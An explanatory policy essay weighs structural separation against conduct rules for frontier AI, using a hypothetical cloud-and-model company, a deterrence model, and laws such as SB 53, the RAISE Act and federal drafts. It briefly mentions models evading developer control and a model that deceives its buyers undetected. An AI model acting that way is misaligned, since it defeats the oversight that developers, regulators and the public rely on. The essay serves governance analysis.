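# Structural separation versus conduct rules for overseeing frontier AI

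## The two kinds of rule and the roles in the AI industry

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. A handful of companies train them. Some of these companies also rent out computing power that competitors use for training, nearly all sell products built on their own models, and all test their models for safety before release. A government can oversee this industry through conduct rules, which tell companies how to behave, or through structural separation, which bars a company from combining certain of these roles. Most AI laws and bills so far set conduct rules. Governments faced the same choice earlier with railways, telephone networks and electricity grids, and most of the vocabulary comes from the regulation of those industries.

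### One company under two rules

A hypothetical company, Nimbus, owns data centers and rents computing power to AI developers, the companies that train models. It also trains its own model and sells it to the businesses its customers are trying to win. When chips are scarce, Nimbus has to decide whose work runs first, and it can favor its own model team. It can also see how much computing power each rival is using and guess from that when the rival's next model is due.

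A conduct rule lets Nimbus both run a cloud and sell a model, but regulates how it does so. For example, the rule might require Nimbus to serve every developer on the same terms and keep rivals' usage data away from its model team. Structural separation forbids Nimbus from doing both, so it has to give up one of the businesses. If the government forces Nimbus to sell or spin off that business, that is a divestiture.

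Competition authorities make much the same distinction when they set terms for a merger. The US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Policy Guide to Merger Remedies* (2004) describes a structural remedy as generally a sale of assets, and a conduct remedy as one that manages or regulates how the merged company does business afterwards. The British CMA's *Merger remedies* (2025) adds that structural remedies are generally one-off and make a clean break, whereas behavioral ones (its word for conduct rules) often need monitoring for as long as they last.

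The CMA also admits that the line is not always clear, and gives licenses as an example. An exclusive, irrevocable patent license counts as structural. But if the buyer has to keep going back to the seller for updates or know-how, the remedy is behavioral, because someone must monitor the continuing link between the two companies. Similarly, if Nimbus sold its model to a buyer who needed Nimbus's engineers for every new version, the sale would formally be a divestiture, but a regulator would have to monitor it like a conduct rule.

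### Grades of separation

Separation can be mild or severe. The Florence School of Regulation's *Unbundling in the European electricity and gas sectors* describes the grades of separation in European energy law, and they fit Nimbus fairly well.

The mildest form of separation is separate accounts. Nimbus keeps one set of books for the cloud and another for the model, so that a regulator can see whether the cloud charges its own model team less than other customers, but nobody's job changes. Under functional separation, the two businesses have separate staff, systems and information, and their managers make decisions independently. Legal separation makes one of the businesses a separate company, though the same parent may still own both. Ownership separation prohibits that shared ownership, and also bars the cloud company from holding a stake in a model company and the model company from holding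 one in a cloud company.

American telephone regulation supplies examples of the two strictest grades of separation. *Business Separation in Telecommunications* (Jamison and Sichter, 2008) describes a thorough form of legal separation from the 1970s, when the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, let the larger telephone companies sell data processing only through a separate entity with its own books, officers, staff, equipment and facilities. The 1984 breakup of AT&T required ownership separation. AT&T had to divest its local telephone companies, and a second rule barred those companies from the main long-distance market so that they could not recreate the combination of local and long-distance service that the court had broken up.

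The important difference between the grades of separation is who profits from each business. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Structural Separation in Regulated Industries* (2001) defines structural policies as those that mainly address a company's incentive to shut out rivals, and behavioral policies as those that mainly address its ability to do so. Separate accounts and functional separation may leave that incentive unchanged. The Florence School has the same concern about legal separation, since the parent still collects both profits. An engineer in Nimbus's cloud business may never speak to anyone on the model team, but the shareholders who own both businesses still gain when a rival's training run finishes late. The weaker grades therefore work much like conduct rules, because someone has to keep checking that the businesses stay separate.

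This also makes the terms ambiguous. Jamison and Sichter use "structural separation" only for separate subsidiaries, and the OECD would not count functional separation as a structural policy. The broad sense, in which functional separation is a weak form and ownership separation the strictest, is more convenient for AI, as long as one specifies the form. Legislators can also combine different forms. European law makes ownership separation the default for long-distance transmission of electricity and gas but requires only legal separation for local distribution. For distributors with fewer than 100,000 customers, it requires only separate accounts and functional separation.

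### Splitting the business or splitting off the checker

A cloud and the model trained in it are successive stages of one business, and a company that owns both is vertically integrated. Separating Nimbus's cloud from its model addresses how it treats its rivals, but its safety testers would still work for the company whose model they test. If they find, a week before launch, that the model will help a stranger break into a bank, their report costs their employer money and may cost them a bonus. To change that, a government has to separate the assessor from the company by requiring an independent outsider to test the model or audit the company's safety practices. Nimbus could keep both its cloud and its model under such a rule.

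There is some reason to want an outside check on AI companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observes that governments often depend on the companies' own reports, which may be unreliable because the companies have growing incentives to obscure the results.

Heim and colleagues' proposal shows how the two separations can overlap. They want compute providers, the companies that supply the computing power, to help enforce AI rules by securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, cutting off those who break the law. From billing and basic hardware data, a provider can probably work out whether a customer is training a very large model and how much computing power the job has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test. But when Nimbus trains its model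 on its own machines, the record keeper and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues therefore want the duties to also cover in-house computing, so that a developer cannot escape them by calling its usage internal.

### Who does what

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. In its example, a person who types a question into ChatGPT is using an application made by OpenAI. When the paper was written, that application called on a model, GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

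A few companies dominate the important parts of chip production. The next stage is compute provision, which takes place in data centers that hold tens of thousands of AI chips each. Narechania and Sitaraman found that Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure dominate this stage. Development means gathering data and training a model on it, which is very expensive. Deployment means putting the trained model to use. The deployer may be the developer, with its own app, or another business whose software sends requests to the model over the internet. Developers also use their models internally, often before anyone outside the company has seen them, and this internal deployment raises separate questions because no customer is involved.

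Evaluation has no layer of its own in that picture. The developer does most of it, both during and after development, but outsiders have some involvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share-listing filing to mean that it will accept embedded evaluators (outside testers who work inside the company) whether or not its competitors do.

The seven companies below all train models and all test them. They differ most in where their computing power comes from.

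| Company | Computing power | Trains its own models | Main ways of deploying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Sells it; also rents some from SpaceX | Yes (Gemini) | Search, office software, cloud customers |
| Microsoft | Sells it | Yes, but not a leading frontier developer | Windows, Microsoft 365, cloud customers |
| Amazon | Sells it, partly on chips of its own design | Yes (Nova) | Alexa, cloud customers |
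| Meta | Runs data centers, mainly for itself | Yes | Its social networks and messaging apps |
| SpaceX/xAI | Sells it, to Anthropic and Google among others | Yes (Grok) | Grok, the social network X |
| OpenAI | Buys most of it from others | Yes (GPT) | ChatGPT, business customers |
| Anthropic | Buys it; plans data centers of its own | Yes (Claude) | Claude, business customers |

*Roles as of late 2026.*

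Amazon and Microsoft have expanded beyond the cloud in different directions. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* (2026) describes Amazon expanding into chips with its Trainium and Inferentia lines, while Microsoft has relied on its dominance in office software and keeps releasing its own models to fill the gap between its office software and Azure. Meta has mostly kept its computing power for its own use, and Heim and colleagues gave it as their example of an in-house provider.

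SpaceX, which now contains Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is the closest company in the table to Nimbus. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that it makes more than half its money by renting AI computing power to those two companies. Anthropic alone pays it about $3.1 billion a month, according to a New York Times figure cited in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026). Anthropic therefore trains or runs its Claude models partly on machines owned by SpaceX, which makes the rival model Grok. Google rents from SpaceX even though it is itself one of the three big sellers of computing power. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that SpaceX also held talks with Microsoft over the summer about a lease.

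The roles in the table are less separate than they look, because companies also own stakes in one another. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are all investors in Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported before the company's planned share listing. The boundaries between roles will also shift. Anthropic disclosed a plan for its own data centers in its October filing, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, describes four futures for the market and finds a risk of excessive concentration in each, but at different stages. A government that splits the industry has to pick a boundary, and the OECD warned that the boundaries between activities move and that adjusting the separation each time is costly.

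### What a rule has to outweigh

Four risks recur in arguments over these rules. People may misuse a model, for instance to attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. A model may act against its developer's intent and do damage that nobody asked for. Competition may push developers to skimp on safety to avoid losing ground to less careful companies. Control over very capable AI may end up with so few companies or people that no one else can hold them to account.

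Whether a rule reduces any of these depends partly on whether companies obey it. The usual economic model of law-breaking fits on one line. A company breaks a rule when

G > p × F

where G is what it gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance that the authorities catch it and make the penalty stick, and F is the size of the penalty. The US Department of Justice reasons along similar lines about consent decrees, the settlements that a court approves and can enforce. It expects a company to obey one scrupulously only if the terms are clear and the company knows that it faces fines or imprisonment. Clarity matters because a vague rule lowers p even when everyone can see what the company did.

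A regulator enforcing conduct rules tries to raise the expected penalty, p × F, where p is the chance of catching a violation and F is the fine. Suppose that chips are scarce and that Nimbus can earn $100 million by making rival developers wait for them, because some of the rivals' customers will give up and buy Nimbus's model. If a conduct rule forbids this, the regulator has a 10% chance of catching Nimbus, and the fine is $500 million, the expected penalty is 0.10 × $500 million = $50 million. Nimbus therefore expects to come out $50 million ahead by cheating. If the regulator hires enough inspectors to raise p to 25%, the expected penalty rises to $125 million and cheating is no longer profitable. Leaving p at 10% and raising the fine above $1 billion would also make cheating unprofitable.

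Separation goes to work on the other side of the inequality. G has two parts, the gain that exists only because the company holds both roles and the gain from everything else:

G = G(both roles) + G(other)

In the example, the whole $100 million belongs to the first part of G. Once Nimbus has sold its model business to an unrelated owner, it gains nothing when a customer leaves a rival developer. That part of G drops to zero, and the original 10% chance of a $500 million fine is more than enough to deter a violation.

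Separation leaves G(other) unchanged. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a separated platform can still choose among its users or charge them different prices. If one developer offers Nimbus $60 million to go to the front of the queue, Nimbus takes the money because it exceeds the expected penalty of $50 million. This is why they see equal-treatment rules as a complement to separation as well as an alternative.

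The gap is wider for safety. Suppose the model business, under its new owner, could gain $80 million by skipping a month of safety testing and beating a competitor to market. That gain doesn't depend on owning a cloud, so the split doesn't remove it. With the same 10% chance of being caught and the same $500 million fine, the expected penalty is only $50 million. Skipping the tests is therefore profitable both before and after the split.

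Separating the testers from the developer can help here by making the regulator more likely to hear about skipped tests. Testers on the developer's payroll have a reason to keep quiet because they share in the profits of the launch, which an outside assessor does not. If bringing in an outside assessor raises the chance that the regulator hears about the skipped tests from 10% to 30%, the expected penalty rises to $150 million, and an $80 million head start is no longer worth it. The assessor may still have a reason to keep quiet, however, if it wants the developer to hire it again next year.

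Splitting a company can also destroy gains that nobody objects to. The Florence School of Regulation notes that the company may lose savings it made by running the two activities together. If Nimbus saved $40 million a year by fitting its data centers and its model to each other, the sale would end those savings. The OECD therefore asks governments to weigh the costs and benefits of both separation and conduct rules, and does not tell them to prefer separation.

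The model fits AI safety less well than it fits the network industries where these remedies were developed. When a telephone company shuts out a rival, the rival notices and complains, which raises p at no cost to the regulator. A skipped safety test may have no victim until something goes badly wrong. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, which limits F, and a catastrophe could cost far more than that. Finally, the inequality describes a decision, and nobody at a developer decides that an AI model will act against the company's intent. A penalty can only influence the choices that make this more or less likely, such as skipping tests or ignoring a warning.

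## The case for rules on developers' conduct

The company that develops a frontier model makes most of the choices that determine whether the model is safe or dangerous. Its researchers choose what to train, its testers choose how hard to look for dangerous abilities, its security staff guard the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), and its managers set the release date. Conduct rules can specify how the company must make any of these choices. If a developer keeps its weights on a poorly guarded server, a law can require better security. Forcing the developer to sell its cloud business might only change who owns the data center, without making the weights more secure.

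Conduct rules are also easier to correct. Nobody knows which safety tests will matter for the models of 2028, and a legislature that guesses wrong can amend its law much more easily than it could reassemble a company it had split. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that regulation should start with mandated transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can track. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* similarly describes California's approach as requiring disclosure first and using the results to design later rules.

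Conduct rules can also exempt most of the industry. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) estimate in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. Those companies would not be broken up, so they would keep the savings from integration.

### What the rules require

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes from the United States and abroad, and finds the same four duties in all nine. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess what their models could do, and take measures against the worst outcomes.

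California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets rules for anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heavier duties fall on "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few things, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The framework must explain how the developer identifies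 dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, and how it protects unreleased model weights.

SB 53 also covers internal deployment. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If they find an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General.

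New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. CSIS found no whistleblower protections in it. Legislators in both states considered requiring developers to use outside evaluators but dropped the requirement from the final text. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, and which requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. Dunne (2026) notes in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction requires this.

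The European Union's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm. Its AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure, and the European Commission can add smaller models case by case based on what they can do, as Third Way's *What are frontier AI models* explains. The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers of these models can meet their duties under the Act. It covers harms the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds developers either way.

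### What a violation costs

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement about its safety practices, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have tied penalties to the cost of computing power, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

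| Law or bill | Status | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed, 2024 | 10% of computing cost for a first violation, 30% for later ones |
| California SB 53, earlier version | Amended before passage | $10 million |
| California SB 53, final version | Law | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

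*Maximum penalties in California, New York and the EU.*

The American fines would be negligible for a company of Nimbus's size. In the earlier example, its model business could gain $80 million by skipping a month of safety tests. If the skipped tests counted as one violation of SB 53, Nimbus would come out $79 million ahead even if it was certain to be caught. Under the European maximum, Nimbus could be fined $600 million on annual revenue of $20 billion, and a 14% chance of paying that would be enough to make skipping the tests unprofitable. The maximum fines under SB 1047 would have fallen in between. For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, they would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one.

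Defenders of conduct rules can fairly reply that this objection is only to the size of the maximum fine, which a legislature can change with a short amendment. Low fines also matter less where a violation is hard to hide. Anyone can check whether a developer has put its framework on its website. It is much harder for outsiders to see whether its staff follow the framework, so a $1 million maximum does the least good there.

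### Regulating the company instead of the model

A law on developers' conduct has to define whom or what it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers as companies. Most earlier proposals focused on particular models or uses, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider poor targets.

The usual way to pick out dangerous models is by the computing power used to train them. SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 operations, on the theory that bigger training runs produce more dangerous models. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it works on a question before answering. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

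It is also hard to say what counts as training. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a crashed training run from an earlier point, or use a large model to find a more efficient design and then train a small model with it. Legislators could settle each case, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold. Regulators would then spend their time auditing how companies count training.

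If a law instead applied to any model with dangerous abilities, a developer that never looked for such abilities would never trigger it, and the public depends heavily on developers to look.

Some risks don't come from a particular model. A foreign government might steal an algorithm that lets it build powerful models. A hostile employee might sabotage the systems that keep the developer's other work safe. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model trained on such information. The two together could be very dangerous even if each would be tolerable alone. A rule applied to one model at a time could miss this danger.

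Regulating uses has different problems. If a model learned during training to deceive people, a hospital or bank that buys access to it is unlikely to find out. Use-based laws can also cover a huge number of harmless activities. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer who posted a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm would affect who saw the advertisement.

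Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate frontier AI the way American law regulates banks than the way it regulates drugs. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise banks because a safe financial product can quickly become risky if the bank behind it is badly run. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier developers are more like banks, since attackers keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards and the developer has to keep responding. Their sample rule would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators can follow that spending more easily than changes in training methods.

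SB 53 already partly takes this approach. It uses a computing threshold to decide who is a frontier developer, but many of its duties concern the company's practices. Its test for a large developer is revenue, so a start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales, which the spending test would cover, could train a frontier model without ever having to publish a safety framework.

A developer could try to avoid the spending test by dividing its research among subsidiaries so that none of them reaches $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labor law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that the tactic would be obvious with so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 addresses the same problem by including the revenue of affiliates. A second objection is that companies far behind the frontier may eventually build models that can help someone make a biological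 weapon, and a rule for the biggest spenders would miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper argues against rules on models and uses and takes no position on splitting companies, but it helps the case for leaving developers whole. If the danger comes from how a developer's models, staff, secrets and security interact, it is convenient to have one company answerable for all of them. The approach also allows for very strict duties. The possibilities they describe range from disclosure, through compulsory risk officers and outside auditors, to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

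### The federal position in December 2026

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, so federal oversight has come from the White House. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. That alarmed an administration that had mostly opposed AI regulation. In June it issued an executive order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to their models before release. On June 12 it also issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, barred non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable.

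The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes the result as a de facto licensing scheme. The government restricted a dangerous model within weeks, which no breakup could have done. But it had no published standard for when to impose or lift restrictions, and ARI wants clear rules partly so that enforcement doesn't depend on political whims.

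On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial proposals from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the Great American AI Act, a draft from earlier in the year, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress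 Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but judged that the suspension made it worse than nothing.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It includes independent audits, incident reporting and requirements that rise with the size of the developer. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes a co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, as saying that it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models. Trahan has since revised the bill, so far without Obernolte. It is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

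Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), that the law should require every AI company to have independent monitors working inside it. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent verification organizations.

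The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government safety standards, both before release and before internal deployment. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs promises civil penalties and a law "built to adapt as the technology changes" in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the draft's measures would take 18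 months to come into force, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once.

A conduct rule can therefore greatly affect how a developer operates. The SAFE AI draft would affect how fast a company improves its models and who is on site when it tests them, without limiting how many data centers it could own.

### What the developers have asked for

The leading developers want federal conduct rules too, though they have generally asked for milder ones. OpenAI's blueprint would write the main duties of the three state laws into federal law, override state law and give CAISI a larger role. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the blueprint's testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools. OpenAI also accepts liability for severe harms without a blanket exemption, but states this only as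 a principle, which someone would still have to turn into a workable legal standard.

Anthropic drafted a bill, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the leaked text. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

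Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The draft would require the court to weigh the harm that blocking the model might do, but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on overriding state law.

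The draft fits poorly with one of the main arguments for conduct rules, that they can change with the technology. It would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and because it would also override the state laws, any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. SB 53 is only a little more flexible, because California's Department of Technology reviews the law's main definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature. A conduct rule adapts quickly only if legislators give someone the power to revise it, as the SAFE AI draft does.

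In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, Google asked for a national framework for frontier models that would override state laws. It also argued that a developer often can't see or control what a deployer does with its model. ARI reports that each of the three leading developers has since published a blueprint for federal legislation.

### The missing standard

ARI's main criticism of the current laws is that none of them requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. A developer could comply by promising two afternoons of testing and then doing them. It could also weaken the promise later, as long as it published the change with a justification within 30 days. ARI adds that all three leading developers have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two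 years.

Defenders of conduct rules can accept all of this and answer that legislators can add a standard of adequacy without changing ownership. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. The SAFE AI draft, published after ARI's criticism, would have the government set the standards that models must meet. ARI similarly wants mandatory standards under government authority, serious evaluation before release, and independent checks that the government would carry out at first. None of its minimum conditions would require a company to give up its cloud or its models.

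The reply is right about what conduct rules could do, but it is weaker as a prediction. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while the modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. California's legislators cut the fine in SB 53 by 90 percent and dropped mandatory outside evaluation. But a bill to break up the same companies would have to pass the same legislatures and would probably meet even more resistance.

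Legislators would also have to work out what "adequate" means. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them. ARI concedes that most of the people who know enough to write a good standard are employed by the frontier developers. It wants them to advise the government without making the final decision, which only works if the government has enough experts of its own to tell when the advice is self-serving.

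## The case for splitting the industry's layers

Advocates of structural separation want to remove the motive for bad behavior, which they say conduct rules leave in place. Most of them come from antitrust, and they developed their case for railways, banks, telephone companies and online platforms before anyone applied it to AI.

### What separations have been for

Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, collected the older reasons for separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019). Her article covers Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple, which each run a platform and also sell their own products on it. Facebook, for example, used technology to see which rival apps were succeeding, and it often made their developers choose between selling to Facebook and being copied. Nimbus would have a similar advantage from its rivals' usage data.

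Khan finds six recurring reasons for past American separations, beginning with conflicts of interest. In one of her examples, a bank that also ran a copper business could refuse loans to competing copper companies, or lend to suppliers only if they favored its own. Lawmakers acted on motive and opportunity, without proof that a bank had done this, because so many other businesses depend on credit.

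Another reason was resilience, which meant protecting essential services from trouble elsewhere. In 2013, after large banks had moved into trading physical commodities, critics asked what would happen if Morgan Stanley caused an oil spill like BP's, and whether taxpayers would have to cover $61.2 billion in damages. When telephone companies wanted to use their spare computing capacity for data processing, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) wanted backup capacity to be available instantly if equipment failed, without other customers competing for it.

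Lawmakers also wanted to limit concentrated power. In the mid-twentieth-century banking debates, they feared that the same few people would control both money and goods, and would use that control to gain political influence. On this view, concentrated power is a problem even if those who hold it never abuse it.

Another, more practical reason for separation was that it is easier to administer. The FCC doubted that it could spot every small favor a telephone company might do for its own data-processing business, "since even the injured party may not be aware of them." Favoritism in a cloud could easily go unnoticed too, since a developer whose training run is delayed may not know whether Nimbus moved it down the queue or a cable failed. A ban on owning both businesses makes that question much less important. Khan concedes that such bans are crude, because they also restrict companies that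 would have behaved well and miss some abuses.

The other two reasons were to stop companies from using protected profits to finance entry into new markets, and to promote diversity. Khan's main example of promoting diversity is a set of FCC rules that limited the big television networks' control over program production. She counts the rise in independent stations, from 65 in 1970 to 340 in 1990, as a success, though cable and video recorders were also weakening the networks in those years.

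### Separating the cloud from what runs on it

Narechania and Sitaraman apply this tradition to AI. Their main proposal is to separate cloud computing from the model and application layers above it. A cloud company would then sell computing power to all kinds of users, much as a utility sells electricity, and would have no model of its own to favor. They expect that it would have to compete by improving its cloud, and that developers would be freer to build products without being pushed into the cloud company's own system.

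The rule would split Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX, while OpenAI could continue largely unchanged. A rule written for cloud sellers might not cover Meta's data centers, which Meta runs mainly for itself. The same uncertainty applies to Anthropic's planned data centers.

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer a ban to a duty of fair treatment mainly because a ban is easier to police. Suppose Nimbus, a cloud company, has to treat every developer as well as its own model team. A regulator would have to compare prices, waiting times and service across customers and decide whether each difference was justified. It could wait for complaints instead, but developers may be afraid to report the company their training runs depend on. Under a ban, the regulator would mainly need to know whether Nimbus is in the model business. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore think fair-treatment rules may be second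 best when used alone.

That argument works only if it is clear what counts as the model business. Narechania and Sitaraman place access to models in the model layer, so a strict ban might force Amazon to give up Bedrock, the service through which its cloud customers use both Amazon's models and other companies'. A looser ban could let Amazon keep Bedrock as a neutral marketplace, but then someone would have to check that it stayed neutral.

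Narechania and Sitaraman also explain why they don't leave the problem to antitrust lawsuits. In a 2009 Supreme Court case, internet providers complained that they could not compete with AT&T because it charged them high wholesale prices for lines while selling its own retail service cheaply. The Court rejected their claim because AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them wholesale, and so no duty to treat them as well as its own business. If Nimbus did the same with computing power, a developer would probably have trouble winning in court. Lawsuits also take years and deal with one company at a time, and AI companies have reasons not to sue their own suppliers.

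Narechania and Sitaraman would act early, because they think the structure of the AI industry is fairly stable even though its products change quickly. Supporters of conduct rules often want regulators to learn more before they do anything drastic. Narechania and Sitaraman answer with the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, governments know too little about a technology to regulate it confidently, and by the time they know enough, the industry is powerful enough to block them.

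Two years later, that looks about half right. A few companies still control most of the cloud, but a law that named the three leading cloud providers of 2024 would not have covered SpaceX. A general ban on combining the roles would have held up better.

Narechania and Sitaraman would let companies keep chip and cloud businesses together for now, because they are unsure how much the public gains from the combination. In the meantime, they suggest fair-treatment rules, rules that make it easier to switch providers, or a publicly owned cloud. Under this approach, Amazon could keep designing chips for its data centers even if it had to give up its Nova models.

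Narechania and Sitaraman call the structural approach "an essential complement to conduct-based regulations" and argue that it can also reduce harms such as biased output. One reason they give is that a map of the industry shows where a rule would do the most good. If bad training data causes the harm, a government can regulate the companies that store and process data. If criminals are misusing AI, it can make cloud companies liable for what their customers do, or require users to have a license. But these are conduct rules, and a government could impose them on Nimbus without splitting it. Their other reason, that separation would give people more options, depends much more on the split.

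### The National AI Charter

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, has proposed a broader separation. On October 1, 2026, she released a framework, not yet a bill, for a National AI Charter Act that would require every AI company to hold a federal charter. In 2021 she introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which the House Judiciary Committee approved. It would have barred dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest.

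Rep. Pramila Jayapal's new framework borrows from bank regulation, including the old separation of commercial from investment banking. Its central rule, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), is that a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both. Jayapal wants to keep chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, so she appears to group chips and clouds together, as Narechania and Sitaraman would for now.

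The framework would also prohibit cross-shareholdings, interlocking boards and exclusive bundling deals. A rule that only stopped Amazon from training models would let it keep its stake in Anthropic, and therefore a financial interest in Claude. On a plain reading, the ban on cross-shareholdings would require Amazon to sell that stake and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia to sell theirs.

A chartered AI company also could not operate in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals. These restrictions go well beyond separating clouds from models. Even if Meta rented out no chips, it would presumably have to choose between its models and its social networks, as would Google between Gemini and its search engine.

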